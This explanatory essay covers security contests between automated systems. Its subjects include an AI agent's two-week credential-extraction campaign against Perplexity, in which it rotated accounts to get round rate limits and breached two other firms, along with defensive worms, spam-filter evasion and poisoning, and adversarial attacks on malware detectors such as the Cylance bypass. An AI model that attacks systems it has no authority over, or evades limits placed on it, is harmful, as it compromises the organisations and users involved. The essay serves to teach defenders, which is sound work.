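# AI against AI in security: how contests between algorithms create new vulnerabilities and leave old ones in place

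## What changes when software defends against software

Computer security means keeping machines and information available to the people entitled to use them and inaccessible to everyone else. Programs do much of this work by filtering mail, monitoring network traffic and refusing logins. Attackers also use programs to find weak systems and break into them. Both sides now use AI agents as well. An AI agent is a language model (an AI system trained on text that reads and writes language and code) connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, so it can take a series of actions towards a goal and adjust them based on the results.

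For about two weeks from late October 2026, an AI agent tried to extract credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a system) from Perplexity, an AI search company. It was looking for credentials that would open Amazon's service for using advanced AI models. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026), the agent began slowly with a handful of throwaway accounts, then sped up on November 2, sending about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. With some of these, it tried to trick Perplexity's servers into fetching internal cloud addresses that can return credentials. Perplexity's checks blocked every attempt, and the company's own agent platform detected the probing in its logs and alerted the security team.

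When rate limits took effect, the attacking agent switched to newly created accounts and went through more than 40 accounts and about 290 intermediary addresses, according to NDTV Profit's *13 Minutes, 48,000 Requests* (2026). Because each account showed only a fragment of the attack, the defending software grouped the accounts by shared network addresses, mail domains and reply servers, as Infobae's *Un programa de IA atacó a Perplexity durante dos semanas* (2026) reports. Perplexity also added new blocks and set its agents to review the attacker's activity at regular intervals for more than five days. The probing stopped between November 6 and 8. Perplexity is the source for all of this, and it acknowledges that it probably saw only part of a larger operation.

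The attacker was more successful at two other companies. Files it had left exposed on its own server showed intrusions at both. At one, the agent found a customer's credential that still worked, which someone had deleted from the code but not from the code's stored history. At the other, it logged into a management interface that the company had left open on a demonstration system.

Harm in these conflicts comes from three sources. The first is the contest itself, in which each adjustment provokes another and an automatic defence can shut out customers along with attackers. The second is that machine-learning and language systems are easy to manipulate. An attacker can alter an input so that a trained detector misjudges it (evasion), or plant text that a language model treats as an instruction (prompt injection). In *Exploiting AI for Attacks*, Schröer, Pajola and colleagues (2025) warn that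 people often confuse attacks on AI with attacks that use AI, though a single incident can involve both. The third source is much older and consists of human and organisational failures, such as forgotten keys, open interfaces and postponed repairs. The two companies were breached through lapses of this kind, which AI did not create.

### An opponent who chooses the inputs

Most prediction software deals with things that do not react to its predictions, such as storms. If next year's patients resemble last year's, a diagnostic program's average accuracy on old cases is a fair guide to how it will do on new ones. In security, some of the inputs come from an opponent looking for cases the program gets wrong. A filter that judges 99.9% of files correctly gives little protection once an attacker finds one malicious file that it misses and sends that file to everybody.

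Average-case performance is simple to measure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that it often takes only a few hundred or a few thousand examples, from which the tester computes the mean error. To measure worst-case performance, the tester must replace each example with the most damaging variant an attacker could make, then take the mean. Finding that variant exactly usually takes too much computation, so testers approximate it, and a weak search makes the defence look stronger than it is. Random testing is a poor substitute for this search. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, while an attacker who searches deliberately may find it quickly. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) compares worst-case evaluation to proving a theorem,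 since the tester must show that no possible adversary can succeed.

Defences therefore need testing against an adaptive attacker, one who observes a defence and changes the attack to get past it. Carlini and colleagues ask testers to assume that this attacker knows how the defence works. The assumption comes from cryptography, where designers publish the method and keep only a key secret, because a leaked key is easy to replace. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that many academic evaluations still relied on fixed attacks instead of adaptive ones.

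The worst case needs limits, because no defence survives an attacker who can do anything. Carlini and colleagues require each defence to come with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A defence that fails against a stronger attacker than its makers promised to stop can then still be worth having. Average performance also still matters, because it determines how much work a detector creates for the people who run it.

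### Rare attacks and false alarms

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as harmful and harmless. It usually computes a score for each input and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms, in which the classifier flags a harmless input.

Suppose an organisation records 10 million events, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. That gives 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so an analyst who opens an alarm at random has slightly less than a 1% chance of finding an attack. The detector still classifies 99.9% of all events correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.999% correctly.

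Catching the one attack that the detector missed would hardly change the share of alarms that are true. For half of them to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly one in 100,000. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reached the same order of magnitude for a small installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach that rate while still catching a useful share of intrusions, and expected staff to learn to ignore a system whose alarms were mostly false.

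These alarms go to a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems and responds to attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which front-line analysts sort the alarms, a second tier investigates incidents, and a third hunts for intruders and reconstructs what they did. When false alarms keep coming, analysts start to suppress whole categories of alarm or skim by severity score, which creates blind spots that capable attackers can exploit.

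Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied security alerts at a supercomputing centre in Illinois with a security team of nine. Its network monitor produced 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day, and about 0.01% of them related to successful attacks. About 49% correctly matched a security rule but had an innocent explanation, and at least 27% recorded real attacks that had failed, so most of the alerts were not detector errors in the strict sense. A more accurate detector would still raise these alerts, because ruling them out requires knowing about the organisation or how the attack ended. Of the 11 successful attacks in the period, 4 did not appear in the monitor's alerts. This was one research centre with an unusually open network, so the proportions will differ elsewhere.

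*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a language model that sorted alerts by reading each one together with the events behind it and background on the people and machines involved. The model closed about 90% of the false alarms, cutting them from 33 a day to about 3. It also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 scored alerts that showed a real attack, so 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the detector had caught left no alert in the analysts' queue. The test was small, at 114 alerts over a day and a half, but losses on this scale make the filter hard to recommend without a person checking the alerts it closes.

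### Many attempts, and what failure teaches

A defence that stops 99% of attempts is strong against an attacker who tries once, but software can easily try thousands of times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so at least one succeeds about 63% of the time. The chance of at least one success is about 10% with 10 attempts and 95% with 300.

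Real attempts are not independent, however, and this can help either the attacker or the defender. If one of 100 doors is unlocked, an attacker who picks a door at random each time, without keeping track of earlier tries, has a 1% chance per try and a 63% chance of getting in within 100 tries. An attacker who rules out each door already tried is certain to get in by the hundredth try. If all the doors are locked, neither attacker will ever get in, however many times they try.

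Perplexity's defences applied the same access controls to every request, so trying a new file name gave the agent no fresh chance of success. Amazon's logs recorded 3,681 failed lookups over 14 hours, for more than 3,300 different file names, and the agent opened no private files. If each attempt had had an independent 1% chance of success, the agent would have opened about 37 on average.

A record of failures helps an attacker find a weakness where one exists. A refusal can show which check stopped a request, and so what to change in the next one. Help Net Security reports that one agent's files contained 37 conclusions marking a line of attack as a dead end, and that later tasks returned to 19 of these and built on them. TechTarget's *First fully agentic ransomware attack sparks readiness concerns* describes another attacking agent that went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds.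 Persistence also helps attackers. The agent that broke into the AI company Hugging Face took more than 17,000 actions, most of which led nowhere, according to SC Media's *Why human-speed defense has failed*.

Failed attempts also leave traces. Google's analysts judge that current attack frameworks sacrifice stealth for speed, which makes them easier to catch, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Defenders benefit only if they use those traces. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) points out that defences for language-model agents typically retain nothing from the attacks they block, so the attacker keeps learning while the defence stays the same. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an attacking agent took over every machine in a practice network that did not react. When a second agent monitored and hardened the same network during the attack,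 the attacker's success fell to between 0 and 55%, depending on the scenario.

### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion usually starts when an attacker gets in through a stolen credential, a system left open or a software flaw. When the software's maker learns of a flaw, it can issue a patch to remove it. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker exploits before a patch exists, whether or not the maker knows about it. Patches protect only the systems whose owners install them, and they reveal where the flaw was. Google's analysts found an automated framework that compares web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw, then writes and launches an attack with no human involved.

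Once inside, the intruder looks for more credentials, uses them to move to other machines, and then takes data or does damage. Security Magazine describes a case in which this took less than an hour. Attackers who controlled one program in a victim's cloud collected its Amazon credentials and used them to explore the cloud account, where they found a stored key. The key let them into a gateway server, from which they reached a database and copied its contents.

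Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, make the common argument that attackers need to succeed only once, while defenders must succeed all the time. That is a fair description of breaking in. After that, the odds start to favour the defender, because the intruder has to get through every stage undetected and the defender has to notice only one. If the defender had an independent 50% chance of catching the intruder at each of four stages, only about 6% of intrusions would go undetected. Assuming independence is generous to the defender, since a team that has stopped reading its alarms will miss the intruder at all four stages.

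Later barriers did matter at the two companies the Perplexity attacker breached. The credentials from the first company lacked permission to use the AI models, and the second company's systems rejected the agent's requests to reach the models. But by then the agent had taken administrative control of a customer's workspace at one company and gathered stores of passwords at the other.

Having several chances to catch an intruder helps less when the stages of an attack pass quickly. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* cites a Microsoft case in which an agent went from searching public code for exposed credentials to extracting secrets from a cloud service in five minutes. A team that met a five-minute target for answering alarms would have responded only as the secrets were being taken. Software can act on an alarm at once by closing an account or disconnecting a machine, but this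 puts availability at risk. Availability means that a service keeps working for its legitimate users, which defenders have to protect and attackers can ignore. If the detector with 99 true alarms and 10,000 false ones disconnected whatever it flagged, and each event came from a different user, it would cut off about 100 innocent people for every attacker it stopped.

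## Worms against worms and spam filters against spammers, 2003 to 2010

In August 2003 two worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer over a network, competed for the same Windows machines. The first, Blaster, began spreading on August 11 through a flaw that Microsoft had patched almost four weeks earlier. Many owners had not installed the patch, and the antivirus company Symantec counted more than 572,000 infections, according to InternetNews' *Blaster 'Fixer' Worm Sprouts New Versions*. The second worm, which antivirus companies named Welchia or Nachi, appeared on August 18. Its author seems to have meant it as a cure, but it disrupted some networks that Blaster had not affected.

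### The worm that installed patches

Welchia infected computers through the same flaw as Blaster. It deleted Blaster if present, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. It also exploited an older flaw in Microsoft's web server software (Bekker, 2003, *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*). UC Davis' *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm* said the worm would reportedly delete itself on January 1, 2004.

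Welchia caused trouble because it looked for new machines by sending out pings, the short messages one computer uses to check whether another is reachable. A few pings are harmless, but hundreds of infected machines pinging at full speed can fill a network until nothing else gets through. Rowe (2003), who worked in technology services at Oakland University, told colleagues elsewhere that the pings had "effectively stopped all traffic" there, adding to the effects of that month's power cut.

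On August 19 Air Canada had to check in passengers by hand at airports across Canada, according to Associated Press' *Computer virus hinders Air Canada operations* (2003). A Canadian news report copied to NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, put the delay at 25 minutes for most flights. The airline's call centres also slowed down, but the worm did not attack its flight operations systems, according to The Irish Times' *Virus cripples Air Canada check-in counters*. In Kentucky, the worm interfered with state computers for vehicle registration, Medicaid, food stamps and child support. A state official quoted in CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* said that the worm did not destroy a PC but could slow it so badly that the machine might as well be switched off.

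The Navy Marine Corps Intranet had about 97,000 users. Blaster had not affected any of its systems, and its managers said that more than 85,000 earlier attacks had failed. Welchia got in, and many users lost e-mail, web access and shared drives. Weaver (2003), in *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, called the episode the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms and cited a press report that three quarters of the network was unusable. *Navy command engages info warfare campaign* put the share of disrupted computers at about two thirds. According to Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003), the network never crashed completely and programs on people's own machines kept working. About 5,000 computers still had problems on August 21, some of them at small, remote sites where technicians had to travel because they could not install the fix over the network.

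Some of the outages came from defenders reacting to the worm. Poulsen (2003) reported in *Nachi worm infected Diebold ATMs* that Welchia infected Diebold cash machines at two financial institutions. The machines began scanning for other victims, which set off the banks' intrusion detection systems, and the defences cut the machines off. SANS Institute (2003) pointed out that the patch had existed for more than a month, but Diebold had not installed it on those machines.

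In September, technicians at the US State Department found Welchia on its unclassified network and disconnected the embassies for nine hours while they looked for damage. Nextgov's *Worm hits State Dept* (2003) reports that consulates could not run background checks on visa applicants during the disconnection. CBS News' *Virus Shuts Down U.S. Visa System* reports that the worm had crippled the database of names, but a spokeswoman quoted in IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus* denied that the worm had infected the database. If she was right, the visa checks stopped because of the quarantine. The quarantine may still have been the right choice, since nobody knew at the time what the worm had done.

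Many internet providers started to block pings of the exact length that Welchia used, although at least one legitimate diagnostic tool also sent pings of that length, according to DShield's *Sobig-F and Nachia update*.

Welchia removed Blaster from machines and patched some of them. None of these reports gives the number of machines, so the benefit is hard to weigh against the outages. But DShield's measurements showed the number of machines infected by either worm holding steady at about 150,000, and Symantec (2003) said that Welchia's traffic was keeping administrators from cleaning up Blaster.

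A better-written worm might have sent fewer pings, but its author would still have lacked an administrator's control over patching. An administrator can try a patch on a few machines first, spread the work over several nights and leave out a computer that must not restart. Welchia's author knew nothing about the machines the worm entered and could not stop it when things went wrong. Because the author had no list of vulnerable machines, the worm had to search for them, and every machine it patched joined the search. Owners had to treat its scans as hostile because they could not tell a helpful intruder from any other kind.

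### Worms that evicted their rivals

Early in 2004 rival worm writers started to remove each other's programs, with little pretence of helping anyone. Netsky, a worm that spread by e-mail, first appeared in February. Its code contained insults aimed at the people behind two other mail worms, Bagle and Mydoom. Some versions deleted those worms from the computers they infected, but the owners gained little because their machines still had Netsky. Both sides kept issuing new versions, and by June antivirus companies had to recognise about 29 of Netsky and 28 of Bagle. Sven Jaschan, an 18-year-old in Germany, confessed to writing Netsky.

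Another well-meant worm, Hajime, appeared in 2016, when Mirai was taking over cameras, home routers and similar devices by trying their factory-set passwords. Hajime got into the same kinds of devices in much the same way, closed several of the network ports Mirai used, and displayed a message from an author who claimed to be securing systems. It stayed only in the device's working memory, so a restart erased it and left the device open again. Its author could also send new code to every infected device, so the owners depended on a stranger's good intentions.

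Sobig.F, a worm that began spreading by e-mail the day after Welchia appeared, opened a back door that could turn a victim's PC into a sender of spam. It also forged the sender's address on its messages, so mail servers' automatic warnings went to people who had sent nothing. DShield therefore asked mail administrators to stop their servers from returning infected mail.

### How a spam filter adds up words

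The early spam filters that learned from examples mostly used a method called naive Bayes. The filter counts how often each word occurs in mail that people have labelled as spam and in mail they have labelled as legitimate. It then gives each new message a score:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum over all words of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The first term is the log of the prior odds, which measure how common spam is relative to legitimate mail before the filter checks any words. P(word | spam) is the probability that a spam message contains the word. A word raises the score if it is more common in spam and lowers it if it is more common in legitimate mail. If the score reaches the threshold, the filter blocks the message.

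Suppose an advertisement scores +4.0 and the threshold is 0. If the scores use natural logarithms, +4.0 means estimated odds of about 55 to 1 that the message is spam. The sender then adds nine words worth −0.5 each, every one about 1.6 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. The new score is 4.0 − 4.5 = −0.5, which is below the threshold, so the message passes. The advertisement has not changed, and the sender can put the extra words at the bottom, where few people will read them.

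The method is "naive" because it treats every word as a separate piece of evidence. A person would see that nine stray words under an advertisement for pills have no bearing on whether it is spam. The formula doesn't account for this, so it counts the stray words in full.

The way a filter counts words can also make it vulnerable. The spam filters SpamBayes and DSPAM counted how many messages contained a word, while POPFile also counted every repetition within a message. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) showed that spammers could exploit POPFile's counting of repetitions to get their mail delivered.

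### Filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described filtering as a game between a spammer and a filter, each with gains and losses. In the main set-up, the spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses 1 point for each word added, so adding more than 20 words is never worthwhile. The filter gains 1 point for each correct decision and loses 1 point for each spam message it lets in. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points for each legitimate message it blocks, depending on the version of the game.

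The sender moves first and finds the smallest set of words that will bring the message under the filter's threshold. When a message looks legitimate, the improved filter estimates how likely it is that a sender started with spam and turned it into exactly this message. The filter treats a message as suspicious if it falls just below the threshold and contains the words a spammer would use to get it there with the fewest additions.

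They tested this on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages when they were unaltered and all 481 once the simulated sender added words. The improved filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the sender replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the improved one missed 164.

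The improved filter did so well partly because the simulated sender behaved exactly as it predicted. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew the other's costs and that the sender planned every message against the old filter. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, who studied similar attacks a year later, called these assumptions unrealistic. A spammer who adds a few more words than necessary fits the prediction less closely.

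Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, with the sender learning from the filter's latest decisions each time. The improved filter beat the ordinary one in every round, but its results kept swinging between two levels. In one round, the sender used the words that looked most legitimate. The filter then learned that these words appeared in spam, so the sender dropped them. After another round of training, the words looked legitimate again.

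### Searching for good words

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words a real spammer would need to add to get half of the blocked spam through a filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which also adds up word weights but chooses them to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. They set both filters to block 10% of the mail labelled legitimate, a high rate that partly reflected users' labelling mistakes.

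Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried it. Common English words worked, but it usually took around a thousand or more of them to get a message past the filter. Words that were frequent in public collections of text but rare in public collections of spam worked better.

A spammer with an account behind the filter could do better by sending test messages. The spammer started with a legitimate message and changed it word by word until the filter blocked it. The resulting message was so close to the filter's threshold that one more word could change the decision, so the spammer could then test dictionary words one at a time.

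| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Public text only, no test messages | 112 words | 149 words |
| Shorter search | 59 words, about 3,100 tests | 20 words, about 4,300 tests |
| Longer search | 29 words, about 62,000 tests | 9 words, about 69,000 tests |

On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But it was much easier to beat for an attacker who could test it, because training had given a few words very large weights and the attacker's search found them. Anyone choosing between the two filters by average accuracy would have picked the one more vulnerable to such an attack. The neural-network detectors of the following decade had similar weaknesses.

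The search is more worthwhile for a spammer when more people share the filter. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable for a spammer to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million advertisements past a filter, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. This favours small personal filters, although a filter trained on many people's mail learns about new kinds of spam sooner.

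Lowd and Meek considered making the filter's answers partly random, but an attacker can repeat each test and average the results, while ordinary users would still get the extra mistakes. They found only frequent retraining effective. Before retraining, adding words from the shorter search to spam made naive Bayes block 63% less of it and maximum entropy almost 100% less. After retraining on spam that contained such words, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. However, the retrained filters were tested on words from the same lists used to retrain them. Against a spammer with a new list, the outcome depends on whether the spammer or the filter adapts faster, and they wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" it is the filter.

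### Poisoning the training mail

Retraining gives the attacker another opening, because the attacker sends some of the mail the filter learns from. Corrupting a detector's training data is called poisoning. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed how to poison SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. Their attacker wanted the filter to put legitimate mail in the spam folder, so that the victim would either stop using the filter or miss a particular message.

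The simplest version is a spam message that contains a whole dictionary. After the victim correctly labels it as spam and the filter retrains, the filter counts thousands of ordinary words as signs of spam. Nelson and colleagues tested this attack on training sets of 10,000 messages, with legitimate mail based on real business e-mail from Enron. When the attacker sent about 1% of the messages, each containing 90,000 words common in online discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

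Even at 1% of the messages, the attack was not very subtle, because the attacker's messages were enormous. At 2%, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined. A limit on message length would presumably have caught them, though Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker could adapt to such checks.

A narrower attack was much harder to spot. Nelson and colleagues imagined a company that wants a customer to miss a competitor's bid. The company sends the customer spam containing words that the bid will probably use, such as the competitor's name and products. In a mailbox of 5,000 messages, an attacker who sent 300 such spam messages and guessed only 30% of the bid's words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the target messages. There were only 20 targets, so the percentage is rough.

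Their best defence tested each new message before learning from it. It trained a small filter with and without the message, then compared how well the two versions sorted 50 other messages. In a small trial, this caught every dictionary message and rejected no ordinary spam. It failed against the narrower attack because those messages affected how the filter scored a bid that had not yet arrived. A second defence adjusted the thresholds to compensate for the poisoned scores. It kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but almost all the spam went into the "unsure" category, leaving most of the sorting to the user.

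Chung and Mok had already turned Autograph, an automatic worm defence, against its owners in a similar way, as Nelson and colleagues recount. Autograph watched suspicious machines and wrote rules to block the traffic they sent. Chung and Mok's attacking machine first behaved suspiciously and then sent traffic that resembled normal requests, so Autograph wrote rules that blocked legitimate users.

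### Why anomaly detectors mostly stayed in the laboratory

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) had earlier sorted such attacks by whether the attacker changes what the system learns or only probes it, and by whether the aim is to get something past the system or make it unusable. They also worked out how much effort one form of poisoning takes against an anomaly detector, which learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm when something differs.

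In their model, each event is a point in space, and the detector accepts every point within a fixed distance of the average of the points it has accepted so far. An attacker who wants it to accept an intrusion far outside this sphere can feed it points right at the edge. Each one counts as normal and pulls the average slightly towards the intrusion. If the detector starts with N points and the attacker needs to move the centre by D times the sphere's radius, the number of points needed is at least

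N × (e^D − 1)

If the detector starts with 1,000 points, an attacker needs at least 1,718 attack points to move the sphere by one radius and about 19,000 to move it by three. Moving a detector with a long history far therefore takes many attack points, although an intrusion that already lies close to the edge needs far fewer. The model is deliberately simple and assumes that the attacker supplies all the new data and has plenty of time.

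Barreno and colleagues suggested retesting a detector on known intrusions after each round of training, and adding some randomness to where it sets its limits. They called these defences speculative, and noted that randomness would cause more errors in normal use. They also observed that the more freely a system learns from new data, the more an attacker can teach it.

Anomaly detection also had problems unrelated to deliberate manipulation. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why it was still rare in working networks after years of research. They argued that learning systems are good at recognising things similar to their training examples, but an anomaly detector has to recognise new kinds of attack. Normal traffic also varies so much from hour to hour that unusual events are often harmless. An alarm indicates only that something is unusual, so an analyst still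 has to find out what it means. False alarms and missed attacks both have serious consequences. Privacy concerns also prevent researchers from obtaining most real traffic, so good laboratory results predict little about how a detector will perform on another network.

These difficulties were all less severe for spam filters. Users supplied a steady flow of labelled examples of both spam and legitimate mail, and each month's spam closely resembled the previous month's. Anyone can tell whether a message is spam by reading it. A missed spam message wastes only a few seconds of the user's time. Blocking legitimate mail is the serious mistake, and a cautious threshold limits how often it happens. Filters did well in a public comparison in 2005, after spammers had been attacking them for several years.

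Defenders also stopped relying on a message's words alone. SpamAssassin, a widely used filter, treated the learned score as one signal among several. Mail providers kept records of which servers had sent spam before, and began to check whether a server had permission to send mail for the domain it claimed. Spammers could easily rewrite a message, but it was harder to get a new sending address with a clean history. They responded by sending from other people's infected computers, which gave them new addresses to use until those acquired a bad reputation too.

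Filtering also works against spam because spammers have thin profit margins. If one recipient in 100,000 buys a $50 product, 50 million messages bring in $25,000. A filter that stops 90% of them cuts revenue to $2,500, which may not cover the cost of the mailing.

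## Learned detectors and inputs built to fool them, 2013 to 2026

Early spam filters scored each message by adding up weights for its words, so spammers could get past them by adding harmless words. Antivirus programs mostly looked for signatures, which are patterns taken from known malicious files, so an attacker could change a file until the pattern no longer matched. In the 2010s many security companies began to sell detectors trained on large numbers of malicious and harmless files. These detectors can also recognise malicious files that nobody has seen before.

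Many of these detectors are neural networks, which pass an input through several layers of simple calculations. The calculations depend on numbers called weights or parameters, and training adjusts these numbers to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are. By 2012 neural networks were the best programs for recognising objects in photographs, and in 2013 researchers found a way to make them fail almost at will.

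### Small changes that add up

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input changed, often slightly, so that a model gives the wrong answer. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign a picture to a wrong class of their choosing. The search succeeded for every picture and every network they tried, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals. Tiny changes made one network label every photograph in a set an ostrich, though it had classified the originals correctly.

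Random changes are much less effective than adversarial ones. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the model still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such changes work because many tiny effects add up. Suppose a detector measures 1,000 features of an input, such as the brightness of each pixel, and gives each one a weight of +0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who wants a higher score moves every feature by 0.05, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each move adds 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the score, so together they add 5. If the attacker picked the directions at random, most of the moves would cancel and the score would typically shift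 by only about 0.16. With 4,000 features, the deliberate shift would be 20 and the random one about 0.32, so the attacker's advantage grows with the number of features.

In a neural network the weights act on the input through several layers, so the attacker can't read the right directions off them. The attacker can calculate the gradient instead, which shows how the loss would change if each feature increased slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues called their attack the fast gradient sign method:

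x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original input, x' is the altered one, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction for each feature, and ε sets how far each feature moves. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People could still read the altered digits. An ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, changed a network's classification of a photograph.

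The explanation is incomplete for neural networks. It predicts that a network will behave like a simple weighted sum as a picture is gradually changed into its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found instead that the network's response bent more often in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The sum of small effects still explains why a simple model with many features is vulnerable, and the attack based on it works whether or not the explanation is complete.

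### Attacks without access to the model

An attacker needs the model's weights to calculate the gradient exactly, but many attackers don't have them. Some can submit inputs and see a score, so they can tell whether each change has helped. Others see only a label, such as "malicious" or "harmless", and most of their tests return the same label as the previous test.

Attackers can use a detector's scores to find files that evade it. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier work by Xu and colleagues on two detectors of malicious PDF files. A search guided by the detectors' scores started with 500 malicious files and produced nearly 17,000 variants that evaded detection, including at least one for each original file.

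An attacker with no access at all to the target model can build a substitute and hope that inputs that fool it will also fool the target, an effect researchers call transfer. Szegedy and colleagues tested this with two digit-reading networks of different sizes. The smaller network misread 20.3% of the adversarial examples made for the larger one, and the larger misread 6.6% of those made for the smaller. Stronger random noise caused no errors in either. The rates are modest, but an attacker can prepare many candidates on a private machine, where the defender sees none of the failures.

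The substitute works better if it closely imitates the target. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) showed that attackers can copy a model offered as an online service by sending it inputs and learning from its answers. Hiding the scores and returning only labels slowed the copying but did not prevent it. One of the paper's methods extended Lowd and Meek's search for the threshold of a spam filter.

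### Malware that still has to run

Changing a few bytes in a program may stop it from starting, a problem that doesn't arise when an attacker changes a few pixels in a photograph. Early attacks on malware detectors often ignored this. Anderson and colleagues cite an attack on an Android malware detector that reported evasion rates of 50% to 84%. The attack changed only the list of features the detector would see, and nobody built working apps to match the altered lists.

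Anderson and colleagues altered real Windows programs using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Their program could add unused material to a malicious file, rename its internal sections or compress it, and it earned a reward if the detector then labelled the file harmless. It received only the label from the detector and could make up to ten changes to each file. The detector had been trained on 100,000 files, and its threshold was set to catch 90% of malicious files and wrongly flag about 1% of harmless ones.

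The attacking program achieved evasion rates of 10% to 24% on files it had not seen in training, depending on the type of malware. Random changes achieved 9% to 23%. With at most 200 files in each group, the difference could be chance, so the experiment mostly showed that the detector was vulnerable to simple changes. Commercial products also detected fewer of the altered files. On VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, a typical ransomware sample went from about 52 detections out of 65 to about 16 after the program altered it. VirusTotal does not run every component of these products, so the full versions may have caught more.

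Anderson and colleagues also ran ten of the altered files and found that only eight worked properly, although they had chosen changes that were not supposed to break them. An evasion rate that includes broken files overstates the danger, because those files are useless to an attacker. The study is too old to show what attackers can do now, but later studies still have to check that altered malware runs.

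### Two bypasses of commercial products

In July 2019 the Australian security company Skylight Cyber published *Cylance, I Kill You!*, which described a way to get malicious files past the antivirus software of Cylance, which BlackBerry had bought. Cylance's program gave each file a score from −1,000, for the most malicious, to +1,000. It used about 7,000 features, many of which depended on text inside the file. The program also had a list of exceptions for a few dozen families of trusted software, including a popular video game. The researchers guessed that Cylance had trained the model to accept this game, so they copied text from the game's program file onto the end of malicious files, where it did not affect how those files ran.

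The Cylance model's score for Mimikatz, a well-known password-stealing tool, rose from −852 to 999 after the tool was modified. In a larger test, the model classified 88.54% of 384 malicious files as harmless. Early spam filters had a similar weakness, although they were far simpler.

BlackBerry Cylance (2019) replied that this was not a universal bypass. It said the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances, and that the product had other protections, such as script and memory control. However, Skylight Cyber had run altered files on machines with the product installed, and nothing stopped them. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) notes that the technique succeeded 50% of the time in the company's own tests, which is still often enough for an attacker who can prepare several files.

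The company patched the product automatically on July 21, three days after learning of the flaw. It removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering, and changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, expected these changes to make similar attacks harder but did not expect an easy solution, because attackers could almost certainly still exploit the remaining features. In September, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition and said it could not check the company's statement that the business edition was fixed.

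Skylight Cyber's staff wrote that, given time and expertise, they had always been able to get a particular file past a particular antivirus product. This time they found a single change that worked on most files. Finding it took skilled work, but anyone could then reuse it. A company that installs the same model on every customer's machine gives attackers a copy to study and many targets if they succeed.

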